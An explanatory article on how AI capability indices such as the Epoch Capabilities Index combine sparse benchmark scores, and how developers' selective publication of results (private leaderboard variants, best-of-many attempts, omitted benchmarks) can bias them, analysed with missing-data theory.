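# Selective benchmark disclosure and the bias it introduces into AI capability indices

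## How many benchmark scores become one capability index

Selective benchmark disclosure means publishing an AI model's better test results while withholding worse ones, or not running tests on which the model seems likely to do badly. AI developers usually announce a new model with a table of test results that they have chosen themselves. Some organisations combine these results with scores from other sources into a capability index, a single number per model that readers use to rank models and judge how fast AI is improving. If the announced results overstate a model's capability, the index may overstate it too, by an amount that depends on how the index combines scores.

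### Benchmarks and why they wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. The tasks might be competition mathematics problems, bugs to fix in real software, or graduate-level science questions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users and policymakers do not much care about any particular score. They want to know, for example, whether a system can do mathematics, and one mathematics benchmark gives only some evidence of that.

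A benchmark score is also informative only for a short time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, after which the leading models all score close to the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them. For example, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a set of commonsense language puzzles from 2019. A benchmark also fails to separate models that are too weak for it. OpenAI's first two language models, GPT and GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better of the two. A benchmark is therefore informative only about models in the middle of its range, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, observes that models now spend very little time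 there. Anyone who wants to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 will struggle to find a single test that is informative about both, which is why a single scale that spans many tests would be useful.

### Averaging a fixed set of tests

The obvious way to build such a scale is to give every model the same tests and average the scores. The company Artificial Analysis does this, and runs the tests itself under identical conditions for all models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted 25%. Weights differ within a category. Coding, for example, consists of FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), in which models change the code of open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), in which they carry out tasks at a command line.

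The index is the average of four category scores. In a snapshot from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category. These average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. Rounding and one frozen component account for such small differences. Scores must be in the same units before they can be averaged. The largest knowledge-work test produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. An Elo of 1,500 then counts as 50%.

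The data behind a capability index can be arranged in a score table, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. A cell is empty when there is no score for that model on that benchmark. If a single evaluator runs every model on a fixed set of benchmarks, every cell is filled. A developer who withholds a bad result then has no effect on the table, because the evaluator doesn't use scores reported by developers.

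Under this approach, somebody must pay for every run, and the evaluator has to keep replacing tests as they saturate. Scores from different versions of the index are therefore not comparable. At the end of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 on version 4.0, according to lmlearning.cn's Chinese leaderboard page, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*. In the middle of June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 56 on version 4.1. The drop presumably came from the change in the index, not from a change in the model. Even a minor update can affect results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores rose slightly across the updated evaluations. These changes matter little to someone choosing a model this month, but they matter a good deal to someone who wants a continuous line from 2023 to the present, because that would require running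 old models on new tests, where many of them would score close to zero.

### Stitching together whatever scores exist

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, instead uses existing scores from Epoch AI's own runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. It estimates each model's capability from all of these scores together, and doesn't require any model to have been tested on every benchmark.

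The method comes from item response theory, a branch of educational statistics that compares students who sat different exams. If one class scores 80% on an easy exam and another scores 60% on a hard one, we can't compare the classes until we know how much harder the second exam was. We can work that out if some students sat both. Item response theory normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Epoch AI applies the same idea to overall percentage scores because many benchmarks have no published question-level results.

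Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines one quantity for each model and two for each benchmark. A model has an ability (Epoch AI's own word is "capability"). A benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability at which a model should score 50% on it, and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise as ability passes that point. The formula connecting them is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

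This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 0.5. The curve flattens near 1 when ability is far above difficulty and near 0 when it is far below, which reproduces saturation at both ends.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

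| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Ability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model of ability 150 is 4.6 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty. Multiplying that gap by the benchmark's slope gives 0.966, so the predicted score is 1/(1 + exp(−0.966)), or about 72%. On WeirdML, the same 4.6-point gap gives a predicted score of only 59%.

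We can also run the curve backwards, from a score p to the ability it implies:

ability = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p)) / slope

Near the middle of the curve, one extra percentage point of score implies about 0.2 points more ability on ARC-AGI and about 0.5 on WeirdML. The same random error in the score therefore causes a larger error in estimated ability on a benchmark with a shallower slope, so the fit should give that benchmark less weight. Near the top of any benchmark's curve, each percentage point implies a larger difference in ability. In 2026 Epoch AI placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 162.5, and in November Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 174 for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2. At those abilities, the formula gives expected ARC-AGI scores of 97% and 99.8%. A gap of more than 11 points on the index, over half the distance between the two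 models that define its scale, is less than three percentage points on that test. On WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, the expected scores are 80% and 91%, which is still a usable difference.

### The joint fit

Epoch AI has only the scores, so it must estimate ability, difficulty and slope together. The example has so far treated difficulty and slope as known. In practice, Epoch AI searches for the combination of all three under which the scores in the table are most plausible.

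No set of values will reproduce the scores exactly. A model's deviation on a benchmark is how far its score is above or below the score its overall ability predicts. For example, a model of ability 150 that gets 62% on ARC-AGI when its ability predicts 72% has a deviation of −10 percentage points. Deviations arise because developers train for different things, evaluators use different prompts and software, and scores vary by chance.

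To fit the curves, Epoch AI needs an assumption about how large deviations tend to be. It uses a beta distribution, a probability distribution that allows only values between 0 and 1, with

standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

where "noise" is a separate number for each benchmark. If a benchmark's noise is 0.10, a typical deviation is ten percentage points for a model with an expected score of 50%, six points at 90% and two points at 99%. This makes sense, as a model that should get 99% has little room to do better and would have to stumble badly to get 80%.

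The estimation is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a range of values considered possible before seeing the data, and updates it using the scores. The priors for ability and difficulty are wide and flat. A computer then draws thousands of complete sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes, and sets that fit the scores better appear more often. A model's index value is its average ability across the draws, and the middle 90% of its ability values forms its uncertainty interval.

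The data do not determine the scale of the index. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. One index point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

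Because all the estimates come from one calculation, they also depend on one another. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's value may shift slightly when new results arrive for other models, even if its own scores stay the same. A new score can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and so change what every older score on that benchmark implies about a model's capability.

### What changed from the 2025 version

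The version that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025 uses the same curve but a simpler least-squares fit, which minimises the sum of the squared deviations plus a small penalty on extreme values. It also uses a different scale, with WinoGrande's difficulty set to 0 and its slope to 1. This places the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. If that gap of 0.84 corresponds to the 20 points between the anchors of the current index, one unit in the paper equals roughly 24 index points. The conversion helps in reading the paper's results, but it is only approximate because the two fits use different data and noise assumptions.

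The change of method affects how much each score counts. Least squares penalizes a miss of five percentage points equally at every expected score. Under the beta distribution, with noise of 0.10, five points is half a standard deviation for a model with an expected score of 50%, and two and a half standard deviations for one at 99%. The current version also estimates each benchmark's noise from the data, so noisier benchmarks have less influence on the result.

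Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons for the switch, better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly. The error bars in the 2025 paper came from a rule of thumb, which was to change one model's ability until the total error rose by 5% and measure how far it had moved. The Bayesian draws are more useful because each contains an ability for every model, which makes it possible to count the share of draws in which one model beats another.

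The new version uses a beta distribution that cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI clips them to 0.001 and 0.999 before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. It might do so because the beta formula contains the logarithm of the distance between the score and 100%. That logarithm is −6.9 if the clip is at 0.999 but −9.2 at 0.9999, so the weight of a perfect score depends partly on the choice of clip.

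### Can one number describe a model?

Both versions assume that a single ability lies behind all of a model's scores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false but adopt it for simplicity. The defence is that benchmarks rank models fairly similarly. Epoch AI took a group of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common, and compared how each pair ranked those models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If mathematics scores correlate with coding scores nearly as strongly as with other mathematics scores, one number will capture much of what the benchmarks measure.

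The figure makes the assumption look somewhat better supported than it is, for a reason Epoch AI itself gives. Models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so a benchmark with results from GPT-2 to the models of late 2025 will correlate highly with any other benchmark that covers a similar span, whatever the two measure. In a related finding, Kearns analyzed a large set of results from a public leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor behind the scores appeared to be a proxy for model size. The correlations are good evidence that a single scale can tell a 2023 model from a 2026 model, but weaker evidence that it can rank five competing models released in the same spring.

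Deviations from predicted scores matter more when comparing close rivals. In the 2025 fit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires working out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

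The deviations are typically about ten percentage points (the paper's mean squared error is 0.0098). Near the middle of each benchmark's curve, that corresponds to about two points of ability on ARC-AGI and about five on WeirdML. Every model therefore looks better than it is overall on some benchmarks and worse on others, so its estimated ability depends on which benchmarks are in the table.

### A table that is four-fifths empty

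Most cells in the table are empty. The 2025 paper covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but its 1,324 scores fill only about 19% of the 6,802 cells. The average model has between seven and eight scores. From these scores, the fit must estimate 253 free parameters: an ability for each model plus a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, minus the two parameters fixed to set the scale. The table is this sparse even after Ho and colleagues dropped the models with the fewest scores.

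What makes the exercise possible is overlap. Consider three imaginary models and two tests, both with a slope of 0.1.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | empty |
| Model B | 80% | 20% |
| Model C | empty | 50% |

Models A and C have no test in common, but they can be compared through model B, which took both tests. A scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. In the same way, C's ability equals the difficulty of the hard test. B scores 80% on the easy test, which puts its ability ln(4)/0.1, or 13.9 points, above that test's difficulty. It scores 20% on the hard test, which puts its ability 13.9 points below that test's difficulty. So the hard test is 27.7 points harder than the easy one, and C is 27.7 points more able than A. In the real table the slopes are unknown too, and estimating them requires several models per benchmark.

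The same example shows how easily one score can distort the estimates when few models link the benchmarks. Suppose B had scored 90% on the easy test by luck. B would then appear to be 22 points above that test's difficulty, and the estimated gap between A and C would grow to 35.8 points, although neither of their scores had changed. When dozens of models link the benchmarks, chance errors like this tend to cancel out, but errors that all go in the same direction do not.

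New benchmarks are the most weakly linked to the others. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet and most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

Many cells are empty for ordinary reasons. A benchmark may be newer than the model, or too easy to be worth running. Epoch AI gives priority to leading models when it runs tests, and cannot run its own tests on a model that a company uses only internally. Such gaps need not do much harm. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the curves 100 times, the median estimate of the yearly rate of improvement barely changed. That result may not hold for scores missing from developers' announcements, because developers do not choose at random which scores to include.

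The fit has no means of telling the difference. What it evaluates is a sum with one term per filled cell:

total fit = sum, over filled cells only, of log(probability of the observed score, given ability, difficulty, slope and noise)

A missing score adds no term to the calculation, so it counts neither as a zero nor as a warning sign. In effect, this amounts to assuming that the missing scores would have scattered around the curves as the visible ones do, with no tendency to fall below them. Epoch AI states that it uses only benchmark performance data and makes no assumptions about how ability relates to a model's developer, release date or computing budget. This keeps the index simple and avoids building in a view about who ought to be ahead. It also means that a model gets the same estimated ability whether its developer never ran a test or ran it and withheld a disappointing score.

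## Which scores developers publish and which they leave out

A developer can make a model look better than it is without publishing any false scores. Suppose a company has two candidate versions of a new model. It gets twelve scores by testing both on three benchmarks, first with one attempt per task and then with five, where any success counts.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
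| Version A, one attempt | 70% | 52% | 41% |
| Version A, best of five | 78% | 60% | 50% |
| Version B, one attempt | 66% | 55% | 33% |
| Version B, best of five | 75% | 64% | 42% |

The company releases version A and announces scores of 78% on the first benchmark and 60% on the second. Both numbers are accurate, and they average 69%. With one attempt per task, version A averages 54.3% across all three benchmarks, almost 15 points lower.

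The announcement omits a benchmark, a variant of the model and a less flattering setting, and each omission affects a score table differently. Dropping the third benchmark leaves an empty cell. Dropping version B removes a whole row, and nobody outside the company would know it was missing. Reporting only the five-attempt scores leaves no gap, because the cell contains 78% where it might have contained 70%. Counting empty cells would therefore reveal only the missing benchmark.

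If the company skipped the third benchmark because it was too expensive to run, the missing score isn't selective disclosure, because the company didn't decide whether to publish it based on the result.

Two other practices inflate scores but don't involve withholding any. Training on the test means the model saw the benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, during training. Misreporting means publishing a number that the evaluation did not produce. An independent evaluator who runs version A on all three benchmarks will supply the missing score and expose any false one. Rerunning the benchmarks doesn't correct for training on the test, because a model that has memorised the answers will get the same inflated score again.

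Omitting a setting is harder to distinguish from misreporting. If a company reports only "78%" for a score that took the best of five attempts, many readers will assume one attempt and be misled much as they would be by a false number. If the report includes "best of five attempts", readers can allow for the extra attempts.

### Unpublished variants and the Llama 4 case

A well-documented example of unpublished variants comes from Chatbot Arena, where Meta tested models before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. On this public leaderboard, users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena converts the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena let some developers test many unreleased variants at once and publish only the rating of the one they preferred.

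"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws on a sample of Chatbot Arena contests from January to March 2025, including the models' answers to questions about their identity. It reports 27 private variants from Meta in March alone, and another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models. Google had 10 private variants over the three months, and academic laboratories had none.

The number of variants matters because each variant's measured rating is its true strength plus an error from the limited number of votes. A developer who picks the highest of several measured ratings will tend to pick one with a positive error, so the expected value of the highest rating is greater than that of any single rating. This holds even if all the variants are equally good.

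Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had an uncertainty of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and a 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. With the same standard error, the highest rating among 27 identical copies would on average be about 22 points, or two standard errors, above their true rating. The paper's simulations are less useful for judging the size of the effect, because they put the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

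The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. One version may be better at what Arena users want, in which case releasing it is the right decision and that part of the gap isn't bias. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually finish training with several candidates and have to choose one, and that private testing has legitimate uses. The bias is the part of the winning rating that comes from luck, plus any difference between the version that Arena users rated and the version that customers receive. The Arena didn't guarantee that these two versions were the same.

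Singh and colleagues could not see the ratings of Meta's private variants, so they could show how many variants Meta tested but not how much it gained from the testing. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they disclose. That interest may have influenced their decision to investigate, but it has little effect on the count of variants.

In the same paper, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was limited benefit on other tasks. A developer who did this could publish every score it had and still overstate the model's general ability.

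### Effort, attempts and subsets of tasks

Epoch AI, in *Why benchmarking is hard*, points out that evaluators make choices at every stage of running a benchmark that can change the result, including how much reasoning effort a model may use, which tools it gets, how many times it may try and what software runs the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, cite differences of 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and of more than 5 points between software packages running the same benchmark. The gap was larger for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to settings.

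Extra attempts can have a much bigger effect. If a model solves a certain task on one attempt in ten, the chance that at least one of 30 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

On a benchmark made up of such tasks, the model would score 10% with one attempt per task and 96% if one success in thirty attempts were enough. Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things.

Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench and calculated its score as a percentage of those 39, according to Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix*, the data set behind Zeng and Papailiopoulos's paper. The stated reason for skipping the other challenge was infrastructure and timing. Leaving it out can change the score by at most 2.5 percentage points. The number of attempts matters more. The data set lists the result as "pass@30", which normally means that a challenge counts as solved if any of 30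 attempts succeeds. Anthropic did not conceal these details, since Microsoft's curators worked from public documents, but copying the percentage into a table beside a rival's single-attempt score would still produce a misleading comparison.

Developers can avoid the problem by publishing results for more than one setting. ByteDance reported both an average over eight attempts and a best-of-eight result for its Seed-Thinking-v1.5 model on Codeforces programming problems. Curators can also set rules. Microsoft specifies a single attempt on all 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, and excludes results from subsets or from choosing the best of several runs.

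### Benchmarks missing from announcements

An omitted benchmark is harder to investigate than an omitted variant on a public leaderboard, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company discarded the result or never ran the test. The public evidence is therefore mostly patterns in what companies publish.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the largest part of this evidence by hand for *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. Their data set, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. They coded release announcements but not model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release. They therefore measured which results developers highlighted, and a benchmark missing from their data may have a published score elsewhere.

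Developers differed widely in which benchmarks they reported. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If each announcement's benchmarks were chosen independently, two random announcements would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and the fifteenth most common benchmark less than 3% of the time.

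Baack and colleagues conclude that announcements allow only very limited comparison between models. A capability index faces a slightly different problem, because it can compare two models through a third. But a benchmark with only one score adds almost nothing to such a comparison, since some difficulty value will fit that score whatever the model's ability is. Announcements often include scores for a few competing models, which creates some overlap, but the developer chooses those competitors too.

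Developers may use the same benchmark for different purposes. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. xAI first placed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers also test their models on benchmarks they wholly or partly built themselves. Baack and colleagues counted 36 such benchmarks, and OpenAI alone highlighted 10 of its own.

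A pattern of omission does not show that the omitted scores were low. About 28% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so the year's earlier releases could not have included many of them. MMMU, which tests understanding of images, ranked second in popularity among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones, but a company whose model cannot process images has no MMMU score to report. Companies may also drop a benchmark because it is saturated or because their customers don't care about it. To show that companies chose which scores to publish based on the results, researchers would need the missing scores, from independent runs or the companies' own records.

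In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, looking for evaluations of social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. They found that this reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that it had declined over time for bias and environmental impact. Independent evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only developers can report authoritatively on matters such as their training infrastructure and the labour behind content moderation. In interviews, developers indicated that such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped with product adoption or regulatory compliance.

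A company can thus leave out an evaluation because publishing it brings no benefit, whatever the result. This explanation works less well for capability benchmarks, because companies use high scores to sell their models and so have a reason to publish a good result on a well-known test. Not reporting a score on such a test is therefore somewhat more suspicious than not reporting energy use. How much more depends on how often companies skip well-known tests for other reasons, which neither study measured.

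### How much of the public record exists

Announcements contain only some of the publicly available scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried to collect the rest too, to predict missing scores with a method they call BenchPress. They started with a few prominent recent models and collected scores from each one's announcement, system card, technical report and model card. Whenever one of these documents mentioned another model, they added that model to the list and repeated the process. They then used public leaderboards to fill remaining gaps.

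By May 2026 this had produced a table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%). Zeng and Papailiopoulos then merged near-duplicate models and benchmarks, and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the smaller table. That share is higher mostly because they removed sparse rows and columns, so it describes popular models on popular benchmarks.

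The record has since grown but is no more complete. The August 2026 update contains 283 models, 712 benchmarks and 8,713 scores, which cover about 4.3% of model-benchmark pairs. After the same filter, 15.0% of pairs have a score. New benchmarks are appearing faster than anyone is running existing models on them.

The rules for building the table also favour developers' choices of settings. When several sources gave a score for the same model and benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave the announcement's figure the highest priority and a leaderboard's the lowest. They usually kept one setting per model, the one the developer emphasised. An example record in the paper uses the 100% from OpenAI's announcement as GPT-5.2's score on AIME 2025 and keeps a model card's 99% as an unused alternative. These rules are sensible for predicting what a developer will report, but less suited to correcting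 for what developers select.

It is unclear how many of these scores come from developers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write in their text that roughly half come from a source other than the model's developer, but a figure caption says that about four in five come from the developer's own materials. Microsoft's released data include a source type and a link for every score, so counting them could resolve the discrepancy, but the page describing the data does not give a count.

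The two statements might both be roughly right if the caption includes scores that developers published for their competitors' models. About 50% of the scores would then be developers' results for their own models, about 30% developers' results for rivals' models, and the remaining 20% results from leaderboards and other third parties. This is only a guess, but a company has an incentive to show its own model at its best and no such incentive for a rival's, so counting both as "developer-reported" would combine biases that may point in opposite directions.

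### Where the Epoch index gets its scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies much less on developers. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists, by source, the 59 benchmarks the organisation uses to rate 264 models.

| Source of scores | Benchmarks | Share of benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own runs | 13 | 22% | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified |
| External leaderboards | 32 | 54% | ARC-AGI, Terminal-Bench 2.0, WeirdML |
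| Developers' reports | 14 | 24% | MMLU, GSM8K, WinoGrande, Cybench |

These are shares of benchmarks, so a benchmark with results for 150 models counts the same as one with results for 10. The share of individual scores that come from developers could be well above or below 24%. Epoch AI records the source of each external result in its downloadable data, but its list of benchmarks doesn't include totals by source.

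All 14 developer-reported benchmarks except Cybench date from 2022 or earlier, and today's leading models would score close to the maximum on many of them. Epoch AI added them to extend the index's range of difficulty. Selective reporting of these scores therefore probably affects the estimates for models from 2023 and 2024 more than those for the newest models. Cybench is the exception, and the choice of attempts and tasks described above could matter there.

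Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results, and that relying on their reports alone could bias its estimates. It responds that its own runs and independent leaderboards supply scores regardless of how they turn out. This argument is strong for its own runs, which use consistent settings and, as Ho and colleagues note, cover many of the same models across many benchmarks. It is weaker for leaderboards, because Epoch AI relies on their maintainers to verify the results that others submit, and developers can decide not to submit results where submission is voluntary. The Llama 4 variants were also on an independently run leaderboard, but those ratings do not enter the index, which omits Elo-style ratings because it needs scores between 0 and 1.

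Epoch AI also selects among scores when it builds the index. For each model and benchmark, it takes the highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. A developer therefore gains nothing by hiding a poor low-effort result. But a model tested at five effort levels has more chances of a lucky high score than one tested at a single level, just as Meta's 27 variants had more chances than a single submission.

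A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included in the index. The rule doesn't restrict where those scores come from, so an older model could qualify on developer-reported scores alone, and Epoch AI itself expects bias in that case.

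## When a missing score carries information

A score may be missing from a table because the result was bad or because there is no result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares Indian AI models with foreign ones using only public scores, and marks missing scores "not reported". The public record doesn't show whether the developer never ran the test, ran it without disclosing the result, left the result out for strategic reasons, or had a model to which the test doesn't apply.

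Statisticians have worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the reasons for missing data, and their condition is weaker than one might expect. Developers can be quite selective about which scores they publish without biasing a capability index, as long as their selection meets that condition.

### Three kinds of missing data

The theory comes from Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). For each cell of a score table, let Y be the score the model would get on the benchmark, whether or not anyone has seen it. Let the publication indicator R be 1 if the cell is filled and 0 if it is empty. The visible data are all the published scores and public facts such as release dates. The probability that a cell is filled then falls into one of three cases.

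- **Missing completely at random:** P(R = 1 | visible data, Y) is the same for every cell. Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes this as the case where causes of the missing data are unrelated to the data.
- **Missing at random:** P(R = 1 | visible data, Y) = P(R = 1 | visible data). The probability can vary from cell to cell, but once we know the visible data, the score itself makes no further difference.
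- **Missing not at random:** the probability still depends on Y after we have taken all the visible data into account.

Scores can be "missing at random" in the statistical sense even when developers omit them deliberately. For example, if a developer publishes a model's coding score only when its published mathematics score is above 60%, the missing coding scores are missing at random because the rule depends only on visible data.

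Suppose twenty models have all published a score on benchmark A, where ten scored 40 and ten scored 60. On benchmark B, half of the weaker models would score 20 and half 40, while half of the stronger models would score 40 and half 60. The true average on B is therefore 40.

Suppose first that publication depends only on A. All ten stronger models have a published B score, but only two of the weaker ones do, with scores of 20 and 40. Now suppose that publication depends on B itself, and developers publish any B score of at least 40.

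| | Publication depends on A | Publication depends on B |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models with a published B score | 2 of 10, average 30 | 5 of 10, average 40 |
| Stronger models with a published B score | 10 of 10, average 50 | 10 of 10, average 50 |
| Plain average of published B scores | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Average after filling gaps from models with the same A score | 40 | 45 |
| True average | 40 | 40 |

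The plain average is too high by the same amount in both columns. Filling in the missing B scores from models with the same A score removes the whole error when publication depends on A, but only a quarter of it when publication depends on B. An analyst would not notice the remaining error, because the table contains five weaker models with a B score of 40 and five with no B score, and it would look the same if the missing five had also scored 40.

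### When an index can ignore the gaps

An index that fits all scores jointly does something similar to filling the gaps from A, because it uses each model's visible scores to estimate that model's likely scores on other benchmarks. Rubin shows that ignoring the process behind the gaps is appropriate in a Bayesian analysis like Epoch AI's if the data are missing at random and the parameters of the publication process are "distinct" from those the analyst wants to estimate.

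The reason is a factorisation. If scores are missing at random, then

P(visible scores and pattern of gaps) = P(visible scores | abilities, difficulties, slopes, noise) × P(pattern of gaps | visible scores)

Only the first factor contains the abilities. The second multiplies the plausibility of every possible set of abilities by the same number, so dropping it doesn't change how the sets compare. If scores are missing not at random, the second factor also contains the missing scores, which depend on the abilities. Dropping it then discards evidence about the abilities, and the estimates will generally be wrong.

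The parameters are distinct if knowing how a developer decides what to publish would not help us estimate its models' ability. This condition might fail if rich companies both build stronger models and test them more thoroughly. The number of scores a model has would then itself be evidence of ability, and an index that ignores missing scores would not use that evidence.

Rubin sets a stricter requirement for statistics based on imagined repetitions of the data collection, such as ordinary confidence intervals. The visible data must also be "observed at random", meaning roughly that the same gaps would have been just as likely if the visible scores had been different. Data that are both missing at random and observed at random are close to missing completely at random. Ho and colleagues simulated this easy case by dropping benchmarks at random from their table, and found that the trend barely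 moved.

Whether a score is missing at random depends on which visible data the analyst uses. Suppose a developer skips a benchmark because its model has a poor public rating on Chatbot Arena. An analyst who includes Arena ratings can treat the gap as missing at random. Epoch AI's index leaves out Elo-style ratings, so for the index the same gap is missing not at random if the rating helps predict the missing score beyond what the model's other scores can.

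### Five reasons for an empty cell

| Why the cell is empty | What publication depends on | Kind of missing data |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark did not exist yet | Release dates | At random |
| The developer could not afford the run | Price and budget | At random, if budget adds nothing to what visible data predict about the score |
| Public scores already predicted a poor result | Published scores | At random |
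| A private forecast predicted a poor result | Inside information about the score | Not at random |
| The developer ran the test and withheld the result | The score itself | Not at random |

A model from 2023 has no announced score on a benchmark from 2026 because of when each was released, and both dates are public. The score isn't missing completely at random, since older models are weaker and most would have scored badly. But the index already accounts for this weakness through their scores on older benchmarks.

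Lack of money is a less clear-cut reason for a missing score. Agarwal and Jain surveyed eight fields and found no published scores in any of them for ten of the twelve organisations whose AI models the Indian government supports. Small budgets, unfinished models or bad results could each explain that. A company that can pay for only five benchmark runs will probably begin with the tests on which it expects to do well, so lack of money alone does not explain which scores are missing.

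The case of public scores predicting a poor result is the surprising one. It is a clear example of selective disclosure, because the developer skips a test on which it expects to do badly. But suppose the model has already published scores of 30% on two mathematics benchmarks, and the developer skips a harder third one. An index that fits all the scores together will expect a low score on the third benchmark anyway, so the developer gains nothing there by skipping it. (It does gain with readers who simply average the announced results.)

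The same reasoning applies to scores that everyone expects to be high. None of the leading foreign models in Agarwal and Jain's comparison has a reported score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scores 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. Leading developers have dropped these tests because they are saturated, so the missing scores are almost certainly high. Anyone can predict this from the scores those developers do publish.

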